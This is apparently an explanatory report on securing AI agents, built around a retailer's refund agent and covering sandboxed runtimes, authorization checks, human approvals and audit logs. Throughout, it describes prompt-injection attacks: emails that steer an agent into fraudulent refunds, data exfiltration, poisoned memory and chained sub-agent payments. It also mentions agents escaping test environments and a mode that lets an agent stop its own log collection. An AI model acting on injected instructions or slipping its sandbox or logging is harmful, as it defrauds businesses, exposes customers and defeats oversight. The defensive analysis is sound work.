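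The four frameworks that Microsoft accepts do not include ISO/IEC 42001 or AIUC-1. Salesforce belongs to the consortium behind AIUC-1, according to Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author is also a member. AgentExchange nevertheless relies on Salesforce's own security test. For now, the pressure to obtain AIUC-1 comes mainly from customers. A marketplace could start by displaying the certificate with the agent's version, the tools the agent had during the tests and the date of the last quarterly round. A retailer could then check whether the tests had covered a payment tool before switching it on.

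An integrator that builds agents to order can use one SOC 2 report or ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for many projects, but an AIUC-1 certificate covers a particular agent, and few mid-sized retailers would pay for certification each time. A retailer could instead write a smaller test into the contract. Before launch, someone other than the people who built the agent would send it a set number of emails containing prompt injections, and the test would be repeated whenever the integrator changes the model.

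## Running agents in a managed or hardened environment

An audit can check whether an integrator keeps payment tokens out of its agents' code, but the integrator still has to build that protection. A managed runtime comes with some protections built in. For example, even an integrator that knows little about security gets a separate virtual machine for every session if it uses the standard version of AWS's runtime.

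The integrator still chooses many of the settings, so the retailer should find out who can change them. If the refund agent runs in the retailer's own cloud account, the retailer can deny the integrator permission to loosen the agent's network rules. If it runs in the integrator's account, the integrator can probably loosen them without asking.

### One refund request from email to shutdown

Suppose a customer writes that a parcel never arrived and asks for $80 back. The integrator has built the refund agent on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents. AgentCore supports agents built with any framework, including agents that use models from other companies such as OpenAI and Google.

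When the email arrives, the integrator's software opens a session. According to AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents*, each session gets its own microVM, a small virtual machine with separate processing power, memory and files. If the email tricked the agent into downloading a malicious program, that program could not read the emails in other sessions. But the integrator has to open a new session for each customer, because if the agent handled the whole day's inbox in one session, a single injected instruction could affect every later refund.

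The agent then needs tokens for the order system and the payment service. VentureBeat reports that in most deployments such tokens pass through the agent itself, so a deceived agent could hand them to an attacker. Anthropic's hosted service can keep them in a separate vault. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, the agent's sandbox, the isolated environment where its commands run, holds only a placeholder. The service replaces the placeholder with the real token outside the sandbox, and the integrator can limit this to requests sent to approved addresses. In *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?*, the security blogger hi120ki concludes that this design eliminates token theft through prompt injection. A deceived agent can still misuse a token during the session, because the service will also add it to a fraudulent refund request.

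The payment request then passes the gateway, because $80 is below the retailer's $500 limit.

If the email had also told the agent to send the customer list to a stranger's server, network rules that permit only a short list of addresses would block the connection. The agent could still put the list in its reply to the customer, because it needs access to the mail service to do its job.

By default, nothing in the microVM survives the session. An integrator can add AgentCore Memory, a separate store that keeps information between sessions, such as a customer's preference for store credit. The store might also keep an injected claim that this customer has standing approval for refunds, and starting a fresh virtual machine wouldn't remove it. The integrator could reduce this risk by having an ordinary program write to the store from the retailer's records instead of letting the agent choose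 what to save.

AWS shuts the microVM down after 15 minutes without activity or after eight hours in total, unless the integrator changes these limits. It then wipes the memory, so a malicious program planted in the session disappears. Shutdown doesn't reverse any refund the agent has already paid.

### Default settings of the hosted services

OpenAI and Anthropic offer hosted services for developers who don't want to build and run an agent's infrastructure themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) announced a public beta on 10 September 2026. OpenAI runs the harness, and developers can use OpenAI's sandbox, a partner's or their own. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* describes a similar service, also in beta, that lets customers use Anthropic's sandboxes or their own infrastructure.

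The table compares the protections in these services with those in AgentCore and Windows 365 for Agents, Microsoft's service for agents that need a full computer.

| Service | On by default | Left to the integrator or customer | Options that weaken protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AgentCore, microVMs** | A microVM for each session; encryption; operating-system patches | Permissions, outgoing connections, matching sessions to users, defences against injection | Broad permissions and network rules |
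| **AgentCore, Instances** | A virtual server for each session | Keeping agents that shouldn't trust each other in different sessions | A privileged mode in which an agent can stop log collection |
| **Windows 365 for Agents** | A separate identity for each agent; a reset after each session | Which agents may use which machines; conditions for access | Running without Microsoft's threat-detection software |
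| **OpenAI hosted sandbox** | A separate workspace for each session | The list of permitted hosts; putting secrets in a vault | Open network access, which is the default |
| **Claude Managed Agents** | A separate container for each session | The list of permitted hosts; putting secrets in a vault; approval for commands | Unrestricted network access; commands without approval, which is the default |

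All of these services isolate sessions from each other without any effort from the integrator. They differ more in how they treat outgoing connections. OpenAI allows them by default unless the developer uses a saved template with a stricter policy. The developer can block them all or allow only a list of one to 100 exact host names. The refund agent needs only the order system, the payment service and the mail service, so a list of three might be enough. An agent that researches suppliers across the web would be much harder to confine this way.

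Open access is probably the default because it helps a new developer's agent work at the first attempt. Connectors that run as programs inside OpenAI's hosted sandbox also currently require it, which gives developers some reason to keep it. OpenAI's templates can help restrict an integrator, because a session can narrow a template's network policy but can't broaden it. The retailer could therefore approve a template with three hosts, provided it also prevents the integrator from starting sessions without the template.

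Anthropic's service also allowed unrestricted network access by default when Pluto Security examined it in 2026. The network controls held up when Pluto turned them on and tested them, and Pluto called switching to limited access the most important security change to make. Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup* now recommends limited access unless an agent must reach sites that the developer can't list in advance. If the developer chooses limited access and lists no hosts, the sandbox can't reach any.

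Even the limited mode has an optional setting that could undo much of its benefit. The setting permits access to a set of package registries and code hosts, including GitHub. An attacker could include a token for their own GitHub account in the injected text, and a deceived agent might use it to upload the retailer's data to that account. The refund agent doesn't need to install software while it runs, so its integrator should leave this setting off.

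Commands in Anthropic's sandbox run without human approval by default. Anthropic warns developers that "Model behavior is not a security control" and advises them to rely on network settings and permission rules. The integrator can require approval for each command, but it makes more sense to remove the general command line and give the refund agent a few specific tools.

Agent Gateway is a checkpoint for agent traffic in Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway ISV partners* lists more than a dozen security companies whose products customers can connect to the gateway. A product from Broadcom's Symantec scans requests to models and connectors for sensitive data, without changes to the agent's code. With Okta's product, Google's policy engine delegates access decisions to Okta. A retailer that already manages employee accounts through Okta could manage its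 agents there too.

The customer has to choose and set up these products, so the retailer can't assume that an agent on Google's platform has them. The partner list doesn't specify Agent Gateway's own defaults. As a simple acceptance test, the retailer could have the agent contact an unapproved server and check that the connection fails. The retailer should also ask where the inspection happens. Thales's product runs entirely within Google's infrastructure, but another partner's might send customers' emails to an outside service.

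### Agents that need a screen

Some order systems have no interface for other software, so an agent has to click through their screens as an employee would. Windows 365 for Agents provides a Cloud PC, a Windows computer in Microsoft's data centre, for this kind of work. An agent takes a machine from a shared pool, uses it for one task and returns it. Microsoft then destroys the credentials and restores the machine to its original state. The service is now generally available, according to schneider.im's *Microsoft Windows 365 for Agents*.

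Microsoft reserves these machines for agents, and each agent has its own account in Microsoft Entra, Microsoft's identity system. A separate account is much safer than having a computer-use agent log in with an employee's password, because the retailer can disable the agent without locking out the employee and can tell their actions apart. Administrators can also block an agent from particular resources or require it to connect from a machine that meets company policy.

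Microsoft's identity controls don't automatically extend to an old order system with its own user names. If that system accepts only a shared password, the integrator still has to give it to the agent. A click on a button labelled "Refund" is harder to control than a tool call with a stated amount, because a checkpoint would have to work out from the screen what the click will do. The retailer would be better off with a refund limit inside the order system. Human observation and Microsoft Defender are both optional. Defender looks for attacks on the computer, so it is unlikely to recognise an unjustified refund entered through the normal screens.

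### OpenShell and the Open Agent Safety Platform

A hardened environment applies similar restrictions without tying the agent to one provider's cloud. On 28 September 2026 the chip company NVIDIA launched its Open Agent Safety Platform, which combines an open-source runtime called OpenShell with an optional hardware monitor called Sentry. *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that more than 100 organisations are working with the platform, including Anthropic, Microsoft and Salesforce. That figure doesn't measure how many of them run customers' agents on it.

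NVIDIA (2026) points out that several AI developers had recently reported agents breaking out of test environments and reaching systems that should have been off limits. It compares its platform to the web browser, which became safer when browser makers isolated each page in a sandbox instead of relying on website developers to behave. The platform likewise enforces its rules outside the agent, where text from the model can't alter them.

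OpenShell has four parts, which NVIDIA describes as follows:

- **The sandbox** holds the agent and restricts the files and network connections it can use, including for any programs the agent starts.
- **The supervisor** checks outgoing requests and adds real credentials only after the request has passed.
- **The Gateway** manages many sandboxes and their policies. Despite its name, it is a control plane, the administrative system for the agents, and the supervisor is the checkpoint that each request passes.
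- **The policy prover** uses formal logic to test whether a policy stays within a boundary set by the operator. If it doesn't, the prover identifies a specific action that would cross the boundary.

The prover could help the retailer check an integrator's proposed changes. Suppose the retailer sets a boundary under which its agents may read orders but never delete them. The integrator then proposes a policy with 40 rules, two of which together permit deletion. A human reviewer could easily miss the combination, but the prover should produce the deletion as an example of a violation. Its answer covers only the permissions in its model of the policy, so it doesn't show whether the boundary is sensible.

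#### What "deny by default" covers

OpenShell blocks every outgoing connection that its policy doesn't list, as NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* explains. The policy must also name the program that may make each connection. If the agent tries to connect to an unlisted address, OpenShell holds the request for a person to review. This default is stricter than OpenAI's, and the integrator has to justify each exception.

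The basic software image comes with a policy that already permits connections for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and for common tasks such as installing packages, according to NVIDIA's *Which sandbox runtime blocks unauthorized agent network connections during development by default?* (2026). These permissions suit a programmer, but the retailer's integrator should replace them with a policy for refunds.

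The other qualification is that, unless the integrator turns on inspection, OpenShell checks only the address and program for a connection and passes the data through unread. Inspection defaults to "audit" mode, in which OpenShell records a forbidden request but still forwards it. Suppose a rule lets the agent read past payments but not create new ones. In audit mode, an injected email could still lead the agent to create a payment, and the retailer would find out from the log. The integrator has to choose "enforce" mode for OpenShell to block the request.

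NVIDIA recommends starting in audit mode because a mistaken rule could otherwise stop the agent from working. That's reasonable during a trial with a test account. For a live payment service, the retailer should require the switch to "enforce" before launch, since an integrator under pressure to deliver could easily forget it.

File restrictions have a similar gap. If the underlying Linux system is too old to support them, OpenShell by default starts the agent without them and raises a high-severity warning. The integrator can choose a stricter setting under which the agent doesn't start.

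#### The hardware monitor

Sentry runs on a BlueField-4, a separate NVIDIA processor that handles a server's network traffic. In NVIDIA's design, the server can reach the model only through this processor. NVIDIA (2026) uses it to inspect the agent's communications and the memory of the agent's environment, independently of the main machine's software. The processor can also isolate an agent within milliseconds.

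This protects against an attacker or agent that takes over the main machine and disables its software controls. A mid-sized retailer is unlikely to buy such hardware for one refund agent, but a cloud company could install it and spread the cost across many customers. NVIDIA sells the processors, so it would benefit. OpenShell works without the processors, and NVIDIA supports running it on a company's own servers, including those with no outside connection. Mascellino reports that developers can also extend it to Arm and Intel machines.

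An integrator could therefore give the refund agent much the same controls on the retailer's own server as in a public cloud. The retailer would depend less on one cloud company, but somebody would have to install updates, read the logs and respond to blocked requests. A managed runtime leaves less of this work to a small IT team.

### Published weaknesses and their remedies

Providers describe many of the weaknesses of these runtimes in their own documentation. AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* warns that any code inside a microVM can obtain the credentials of the agent's execution role, the set of AWS permissions it runs with. An injected instruction to run a short command might therefore expose those credentials. AWS advises developers to restrict the role to the permissions the agent needs. It also tells them not to use the permissions generated by its command-line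 tool for agents in production, because they are too broad. An integrator in a hurry might well leave the generated permissions in place, and AWS could help by refusing to run a live agent with them.

AWS checks whether the integrator's software may use the agent, but not whether a session belongs to the customer using it. Suppose the retailer offers the refund agent as a chat service on its website. If the integrator accepts a session number from the customer's browser without checking it, one customer could submit another's number and enter that person's conversation. The integrator therefore has to match sessions to customers on its own server. For high-security services, AWS recommends giving each user or group of users a separate AWS identity so that AWS's access controls can keep them apart.

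Isolation is weaker in AgentCore Instances, the version for agents that work together on a virtual server in the customer's account. InfoQ (2026) describes several specialised agents sharing a folder of code, tests and documentation. It reports that AWS presents the service as a complement to microVMs. AWS's *Security model and permissions for Runtime Instances* says that agents on the same instance can read each other's credentials. If the retailer ran the refund agent there beside one that reads suppliers' emails, a malicious supplier might use the second agent to reach the refund agent's payment permissions. AWS advises customers to put agents with different permissions in separate sessions.

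The Instances version also has an optional privileged mode, in which the agent runs alone but can stop the components that collect its logs. AWS can still shut down the instance, and its account records show who turned the mode on. The refund agent doesn't need this mode, and the retailer can restrict who selects it.

Pluto found that the sandbox in Anthropic's service could reach some of Anthropic's own systems as well as the hosts on the developer's list. Pluto considers this expected, because the service needs those connections to operate, but advises customers to include them when assessing the risk. Anthropic also keeps no version history of a sandbox's settings. After a leak, the retailer might be unable to tell which hosts the agent could reach at the time, unless the integrator had kept its own record.

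A failing checkpoint can stop legitimate work too. In April 2026, users of OpenAI's hosted shell tool, which also lets a model run commands in a container, reported in *Responses API Outage* that connections to hosts on their approved lists were failing. Such a fault would delay the retailer's refunds, though a delay is usually better than letting the agent connect anywhere. An integrator with angry customers may still be tempted to turn the restriction off, and then forget to turn it back on.

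### Speed and price

Starting an isolated environment takes time. Anthropic originally kept the agent's main loop in the same container as its tools, so the model couldn't begin until the container was ready. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how the company later separated the two. According to Trilogy AI's *The Plumbing Wars*, this cut the median wait for the model's first output by about 60%, and the 95th-percentile wait, which one session in 20 exceeds, by more than 90%. The separation also helps keep credentials away from the agent's code.

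NVIDIA (2026) reports that in tests by the cloud company CoreWeave, sandboxes started more than three times as fast on NVIDIA's Vera processor as on a leading conventional one, and agents completed their work cycles 1.8 times as fast. These figures compare two processors, so they don't measure how much OpenShell slows an agent down. A delay of a few seconds would hardly matter to a customer waiting for an emailed refund, but it could be annoying in a live chat.

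Providers also charge in different ways. OpenAI charges no extra fee for the Agents API, but developers pay for the model, the tools and the time its hosted containers run. Microsoft charges for the computing agents use on Cloud PCs, and during the public preview it also required licences for Agent 365 and Intune, its device-management service. OpenShell is free to download. For one refund agent, the retailer's larger expense may be paying the integrator to write and test the rules, which it must do on any platform. Moving those rules to another provider later could take more of the integrator's time.

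Managed hosting can also reduce privacy. Anthropic stores the transcripts of managed sessions until the customer deletes them, and the hosted service isn't eligible for its zero-retention arrangement. The retailer would need to decide how long to keep its customers' emails there and make somebody responsible for deleting them.

### Permitted actions with bad reasons

Any of these environments could allow an $80 refund for a parcel that did arrive, because the request looks the same to the platform as a justified one. It goes to an approved address with a valid token, and every control works as intended.

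NVIDIA's browser comparison has the same limit. A browser's sandbox stops a malicious page from infecting the rest of the computer, but people still type their passwords into fake banking sites. A prompt injection can similarly succeed without escaping the sandbox, by getting the agent to use access it already has.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that a runtime can restrict the resources an agent can reach without settling the authority under which it acts. The paper proposes a legal register that ties each agent to a responsible person. The refund agent more immediately needs a check on the reason for the payment. The retailer could have an ordinary program look up the delivery record before the payment service accepts a refund, and send the case to an employee if the courier has recorded a delivery.

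## What an agent should be allowed to do

A managed runtime can enforce limits on the refund agent, but the retailer and the integrator have to decide what those limits are. Much of this work is the same for any agent. Each agent needs its own identity and a named owner, clear rules about whose access rights it uses, narrow credentials, a check on each call, and a person's approval for consequential actions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources on these steps and found few documented deployments that reliably trace each consequential action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated, and let people contest it afterwards.

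### An identity and an owner for each agent

The refund agent needs its own identity, separate from those of the retailer's employees and other software. If it shared an account with the stock-ordering software, the retailer couldn't shut it off without also stopping stock orders.

The owner should be someone at the retailer who can answer for the agent, approve changes to its access and eventually retire it. The integrator's technician would be a poor choice, because they will probably move on when the project ends. Surapani and colleagues also want the identity record to list the agent's tools, the limits of its authority and the period for which it is valid. They recommend a new approval whenever an agent gains a tool, because its powers can grow without any change to its code, for example when somebody connects a calendar assistant to a payment tool.

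On 1 December 2026, AWS previewed IAM for Agents, a service for managing agents' access. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* reports that every agent will receive a verifiable identity with its own credentials, as will every sub-agent (an agent that does part of a task for another agent). AWS wants each agent to have "no more access than the person it's working for". But KBY warns that an agent running under a broad AWS role has all of that role's access, regardless of the name on its identity.

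Microsoft's counterpart is Entra Agent ID, which keeps agents in the same directory as a company's employees. A publisher defines a blueprint for its refund agent, and each retailer that installs the agent gets a separate identity based on that blueprint. A human sponsor is responsible for the agent and its access. The retailer can apply Microsoft's sign-in rules to a single agent or to every agent from the same blueprint, so it could block them all at once after a break-in at the publisher. Entra controls whether an agent can get a token for a service but doesn't check whether a particular refund is too large, so a gateway or the payment service has to do that.

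### Three conditions for every action

When an employee asks the agent to handle a complaint, the agent can use delegated access, acting with that employee's rights. Delegated access doesn't work when the agent goes through the inbox overnight, because no employee has asked it to. The agent then needs its own access, and the retailer has to choose a level, such as that of a junior member of the customer-service team.

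In either case, the agent may take an action only if it falls within the user's rights (U), the agent's grant (G) and the task policy (P). The permitted actions are the intersection U ∩ G ∩ P. For overnight work, the level the retailer chooses replaces the user's rights.

Suppose the employee may refund up to $5,000. The agent's grant covers refunds but not order cancellations. The retailer has also replaced its flat $500 limit with a policy that lets the agent pay refunds of up to $200 without approval and requires a person to approve larger ones.

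| Requested action | Employee's rights | Agent's grant | Task policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund $80 | Within them | Covers it | Allows it | The agent pays |
| Refund $900 | Within them | Covers it | Requires approval | The refund waits for a person |
| Refund $6,000 | Beyond them | Covers it | Requires approval | The agent refuses, and a manager must take over |
| Cancel an order | Within them | Doesn't cover it | No policy needed | The agent refuses |

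The employee can approve only refunds they could have paid themselves. Their limit is $5,000, so they can approve the $900 refund but not the $6,000 one.

Each condition prevents a different failure. If the system ignored the user's rights, a trainee who isn't allowed to issue refunds could get the agent to issue one. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. If the system ignored the agent's grant, the agent could do everything the employee can do, including tasks that nobody wanted to automate. Without the task policy, one email with injected instructions could cost the retailer $5,000.

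### Credentials that expire with the task

Many services accept an API key, a fixed secret that works for anyone who has it, so they can't tell the refund agent from a thief who has stolen its key. Tokens issued through OAuth, a widely used standard for letting one program use an account in another, usually grant narrower access. But Surapani and colleagues point out that an ordinary permission such as "email.send" doesn't specify who may receive the email or why. A permission called "refunds" would likewise cover both an $80 refund and an $8,000 one.

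A safer system grants authority only when a specific action needs it. The refund agent would start with an identity that lets it request a payment but not make one. It would propose an $80 refund on a particular order. If the proposal met all three conditions, the system would issue a token that allows one $80 refund on that order and expires within minutes. An injected instruction couldn't make the agent use that token to pay a different amount or to pay twice.

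Rich Authorization Requests, an extension to OAuth, can carry this kind of detail, but the payment service must support it. If the service accepts only an ordinary key, the retailer can keep the key at the gateway and enforce the limit there.

A token should expire and also work only once, because expiry alone is weaker protection. A token that lasts an hour remains valid for 50 minutes after the agent has finished a ten-minute case.

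### Where to check each call

The check on each call has to happen outside the model, which may not follow an instruction such as "never refund more than $200". Surapani and colleagues compare six places for it:

| Place of the check | What it can check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the model | The proposed tool and its input values | Calls that take another route |
| In the software that coordinates the agent | Earlier steps and calls by sub-agents | Anything outside that software |
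| Around one tool | The exact amount and order number | Hidden side effects of the tool |
| At the gateway | The service, the operation and the token's limits | The purpose of the task, or an untrusted email behind the call |
| At the edge of the sandbox | Files, network connections and programs | Whether a refund is justified |
| In the payment service | The final operation | The person and the task behind the request |

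A check close to the model can use more information about the task but is easier to bypass. A check in the payment service is hard to bypass, but the service may have no information except whose credentials it received. The survey therefore recommends several layers of checks. The retailer could enforce its detailed policy at the gateway and set a simple cap in the payment service. The cap would also apply to calls that never reach the gateway.

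The layers can vary with the risk. For low-risk reading, Surapani and colleagues would give the agent a narrow token and log what it does. For medium-risk actions, they would have a gateway or the service itself check both the agent and the user. For high-risk actions, which in their scheme include payments and external messages, they would require a person's approval. Applied strictly, this last rule would make every $10 refund and every reply to a customer wait for an employee, so the retailer would save little work. With the $200 threshold, the retailer accepts some wrong refunds in return for speed.

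### Permissions that are risky in combination

A refund agent has good reasons to read private email and to send messages outside the company. But if it has both permissions, an email containing malicious instructions can make it send other customers' addresses to a stranger, even though each tool call would look acceptable on its own.

To keep a customer service agent from leaking private email, a platform could let it reply only to the address on the order and include only information from that customer's case. This would be better than banning external messages once the agent has read private email, which would prevent it from answering customers. To enforce the restriction on content, the system has to track where each piece of information came from. Researchers call this information flow control, and it is harder to build than a list of permitted tools.

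An assistant can leak information without reading a forbidden document. One that can read calendars, locations and contacts might work out who is meeting whom, even if no single source contains that fact. Surapani and colleagues think that limiting such combined information is one of the main unsolved problems.

People also struggle to review combinations of tools because there are so many. An agent with 10 tools has 45 possible pairs, and one with 20 has 190. Some leaks need three steps, such as reading a mailbox, saving a file to a shared folder and creating a public link to it.

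A limit on each refund also fails to stop a series of smaller ones. AWS lets customers limit each user's activity across all the tools, models and agents behind its gateway, according to HKU SPACE's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action*. These limits apply to the number of requests, the amount of text the models process and the length of connections. They could slow a rapid series of refunds, but they treat a $5 refund and a $190 refund the same, so the retailer also needs a daily dollar limit for each customer and each order.

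### How AWS Greenlight drafts and checks rules

AWS previewed Greenlight on the same day as IAM for Agents. It builds on an earlier feature, Policy in AgentCore, which checks every tool call at the gateway. A team can write a rule in ordinary language, and Policy converts it into Cedar, AWS's open-source language for access rules (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more*, 2025).

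According to *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026), the new service blocks every tool and network destination that the customer hasn't approved. The customer then selects material such as procedures, security standards and records of earlier tool calls, and a language model drafts rules from it. The retailer might select its refund policy and six months of refund records.

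Like OpenShell's policy prover, Greenlight then checks the rules with formal logic, a technique called automated reasoning. It looks for conflicting rules and for ways the agent could reach something outside its approved access. Frank Dickson, an analyst interviewed in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), explains that it checks every order in which an agent could call its tools. It can therefore find permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous together, such as the three steps that end in a public link, even if no tester has thought of that sequence.

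Before accepting a change, the retailer can see which recorded calls the new rule would have blocked. If the rule would have stopped 300 legitimate refunds last month, the retailer can correct it before it delays any customers. Once the retailer approves the rules, Greenlight sends them to AWS's gateway or to Strands Box, an open-source sandbox. Both enforce the rules outside the agent. Greenlight can later propose updates based on the agent's recent activity, which the retailer must also approve.

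Greenlight rules can also depend on what has already happened in a task. A rule could limit the total refund in a task to $200, so that the agent couldn't get around the limit by splitting one payment into two. The limit wouldn't cover refunds across tasks, so if a fraudster sent two emails and the agent treated them as separate tasks, the retailer might still need a running total in its payment system.

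Drafting rules from past behaviour saves a lot of work, but it can preserve old mistakes. Suppose employees have been approving refunds without checking delivery records. A rule based on those refunds may allow the agent to do the same. The retailer's reviewer should therefore compare the draft with the policy the company wants.

Microsoft's closest equivalent to these checks is its Agent Governance Toolkit, not Entra Agent ID. Microsoft released the toolkit as open-source software in April 2026. Dickson says the toolkit and AWS's earlier Policy feature both act as gatekeepers. In his view, Greenlight goes further by also checking the rules before they take effect.

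### What "100 percent enforcement" covers

AWS's case for fixed rules starts from how small errors add up. In *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026), Matt Garman says that an agent with a 0.1% error rate has only about a 35% chance of success over 1,000 steps. The figure is closer to 37% (0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37), assuming that errors are independent and that one error ruins the whole task. A refund may take only five steps, and the same error rate would then spoil about one refund in 200.

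The AWS director who promised Millward "100 percent enforcement" contrasted it with 99.9%. The claim is reasonable for a precise rule at a checkpoint the agent can't avoid. If the limit is $200, a working gateway will block every $201 refund that lacks approval. But enforcement doesn't raise the agent's success rate to 100%. Blocking a bad call prevents a loss without solving the customer's problem, and the agent can still make mistakes that the rules permit.

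The proof also depends on information from outside the rules. Dickson gives several examples from AWS's own documentation:

- If an identity check wrongly reports that it has verified a customer, Greenlight will rely on that result.
- Greenlight doesn't know who is a manager unless a rule or a tool call supplies that information.
- A rule written for one spelling of a value won't cover another spelling.
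- The permission check covers the gateway the customer names and doesn't establish that the agent can't reach a different one.

Some checks also end without an answer. Despite these limits, the proof can rule out a whole class of mistakes if its assumptions are true. Somebody has to check those assumptions, and a small retailer may need the integrator's help to do it.

A complete and consistent set of rules can still be wrong. Suppose the retailer allows refunds "within 30 days". The sales team may count from the purchase, while customer service counts from the delivery. Greenlight could enforce either version perfectly. sysdesign-wiki's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI* (2026) summarises an interview with Cook, an AWS scientist who works on automated reasoning. He names translating ordinary language into formal rules as a challenge, along with "how difficult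 it is for groups of people to agree on rules".

Other policies don't translate into precise rules. Shashi Bellamkonda, another analyst interviewed by CBINEWS, notes that a finance team can set a refund limit, but a person has to interpret an instruction to use good judgement with upset customers. He also asks what happens when an agent tries something that no rule covers. Greenlight blocks unapproved tools by default. The harder cases are those where an agent uses an approved tool in a way the rules don't address, such as giving a refund in store credit when the rules mention only cash.

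Dickson advises companies to run new rules in a log-only mode first and to name an owner for each rule. He would also keep a person involved in every irreversible action until the company trusts the rules. The retailer could follow this advice by letting employees issue refunds for a month while the gateway records what it would have blocked. The retailer should also ask whether it could take its rules to another provider, since AWS hasn't published export terms.

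### Agents that pass work to other agents

Delegation between agents can weaken even well-designed permissions. Surapani and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One email contains an injected request for a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent but doesn't mention that the user authorised only reading. The sub-agent has valid payment credentials, so the payment service accepts the request.

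Each component recognises the one before it, but the limit on the original task has been lost. Giving each sub-agent a separate identity would help the retailer find out afterwards which one paid, but it wouldn't stop the payment unless the limit was passed on with the request.

The usual proposal is to narrow authority each time an agent passes on work. If the refund agent asks a sub-agent to look up a delivery, the sub-agent should receive permission to read only that delivery record. Macaroons, a type of credential, make this possible because their holder can add restrictions before passing them on. A newer proposal, the Agent Identity Protocol, combines narrowed authority with evidence of where that authority came from.

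Surapani and colleagues consider these designs to be at an early stage. The designs work only if tools and services can read the same restrictions, and the industry hasn't agreed on a common way to describe a task or its limits. Existing cloud permissions can control which categories of tool an agent may use, but the service that receives a call usually can't determine which task justifies it or what the user delegated. Greenlight doesn't yet support systems of several agents, though this is planned.

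The retailer can avoid much of the problem by using one agent for refunds. If the integrator insists on several, only one of them should have access to payments. The gateway should require a case number with each payment request and look up the limit for that case itself, instead of relying on an agent's description of it.

### Approval fatigue

Human approval is the last safeguard for a $900 refund, but it works only if the approver reads the request. Wheatley (2026) reports in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* that companies often have people review an agent's critical decisions, and that many users feel the waiting defeats the purpose of automation. Bellamkonda adds that people who approve every action eventually miss things.

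The retailer can control the number of approval requests by changing its refund threshold. Suppose it handles 400 refunds a day and 5% of them exceed $200. With a $200 threshold, employees would review 20 requests a day. If the retailer lowered the threshold to $50 and 40% of refunds exceeded it, they would review 160. At one minute each, that would take more than two and a half hours a day, and many employees would start approving requests without reading them. They could then catch fewer bad refunds above $200 than they would have with the higher threshold.

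Surapani and colleagues recommend that each request show the proposed operation, its details and the sources that influenced it. For the $900 refund, the employee should see the amount, the account receiving the money, the delivery record and the email that led to the request. The employee should be able to approve the refund once, reduce the amount or refuse. An ordinary program should fill in the amount and recipient from the actual call, because a deceived agent might describe them wrongly.

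Too many approval requests also tempt people to choose "remember my approval", which turns a decision about one refund into permission for all later ones. The retailer could remove that option for payments. It could also occasionally send test requests that employees should refuse. If they approve most of the tests, the retailer shouldn't count on the approval step to stop real fraud.

### What a provider could require of every agent

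A provider could require much of this baseline of everyone and leave the details to the customer:

| Element | What a provider could require | What the customer has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| **Identity** | A separate identity and a named owner | Who the owner is, and what rights the agent has when it works alone |
| **Tools** | No access without explicit approval | Which tools the job needs |
| **Credentials** | Short-lived tokens, where the connected service supports them | How long a task may stay open |
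| **Payments** | A limit for each payment and each day | The amounts |
| **Approval** | A way to pause an action until a person decides | Which actions should wait, and who may approve them |
| **Sub-agents** | No more authority than the agent that called them | Which tasks to divide |

Default settings would matter a great deal for retailers with small IT teams. A provider could set the limit for payments without approval to $0 until the customer chooses another figure. The agent would still work on its first day, but someone would have to think about the limit before it could make payments alone. According to KBY, Greenlight already starts with some baseline rules against data sharing and privilege escalation, in which an agent gains more access than it should have.

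Integrators could supply some of the rules that depend on the business. Millward cites a report in which the research firm IDC sees an opening for AWS's partners to build rule packs for regulated industries. A similar pack for retailers could include a delivery check and a daily limit for each customer. It would save each retailer from writing all its rules from scratch, though one mistake in a popular pack would affect many companies.

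The provider also has to keep registration easy. Surapani and colleagues warn that heavy governance leads people to create agents in secret. If an employee has to wait three weeks to register a simple agent, they may instead run it on their own computer with a copied API key, where the provider's rules won't apply.

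## What an agent's logs should prove

Access rules limit what the refund agent can do, but the retailer also needs to check what it did. Suppose a customer writes in June that a $900 refund from March never reached her. The retailer has to find out who approved the payment, what request the agent sent to the payment service, and where the money went.

The integrator's log may be little help, because integrators write most logs to find faults. A debugging entry might record that the refund tool responded in 420 milliseconds without an error. The integrator can change the format of such a log at any time or delete it after two weeks to save space. An audit log has to satisfy someone who doesn't trust the integrator, such as an insurer deciding whether to pay a claim. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) notes that ordinary logs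 typically record that a payment took place without clearly connecting it to the user's request or anyone's approval.

### A minimum record for one refund

The table shows an invented record of the $900 refund, with the party best placed to write each part.

| Field | Example | Best writer |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent and version** | Refund agent 2.4, with the versions of its model, instructions and tools | Runtime |
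| **User** | The employee who opened the case, or "none" for overnight work | Identity system |
| **Authority** | A token for one refund on order 58213, under version 3 of the refund policy | Server that issued the token |
| **Tool and arguments** | Refund tool; $900; order 58213; card ending 4417 | Gateway |
| **Approval** | Employee's approval at 10:02 of that amount, order and card | Approval system |
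| **Result** | Paid, with the payment service's reference number | Payment service |
| **Time** | The time of each step | Whoever records the step |
| **Linking identifier** | Case 7731, repeated in every record | Gateway, which passes it on |

If the agent's own software wrote the whole record, a bug or an injected instruction could add an approval that no employee gave. Kuehlewind and Birkholz therefore want the user's system, the agent and the outside service to each record their own part, linked by a shared identifier. The retailer could then start from the payment reference in the customer's complaint and trace it back to the approval.

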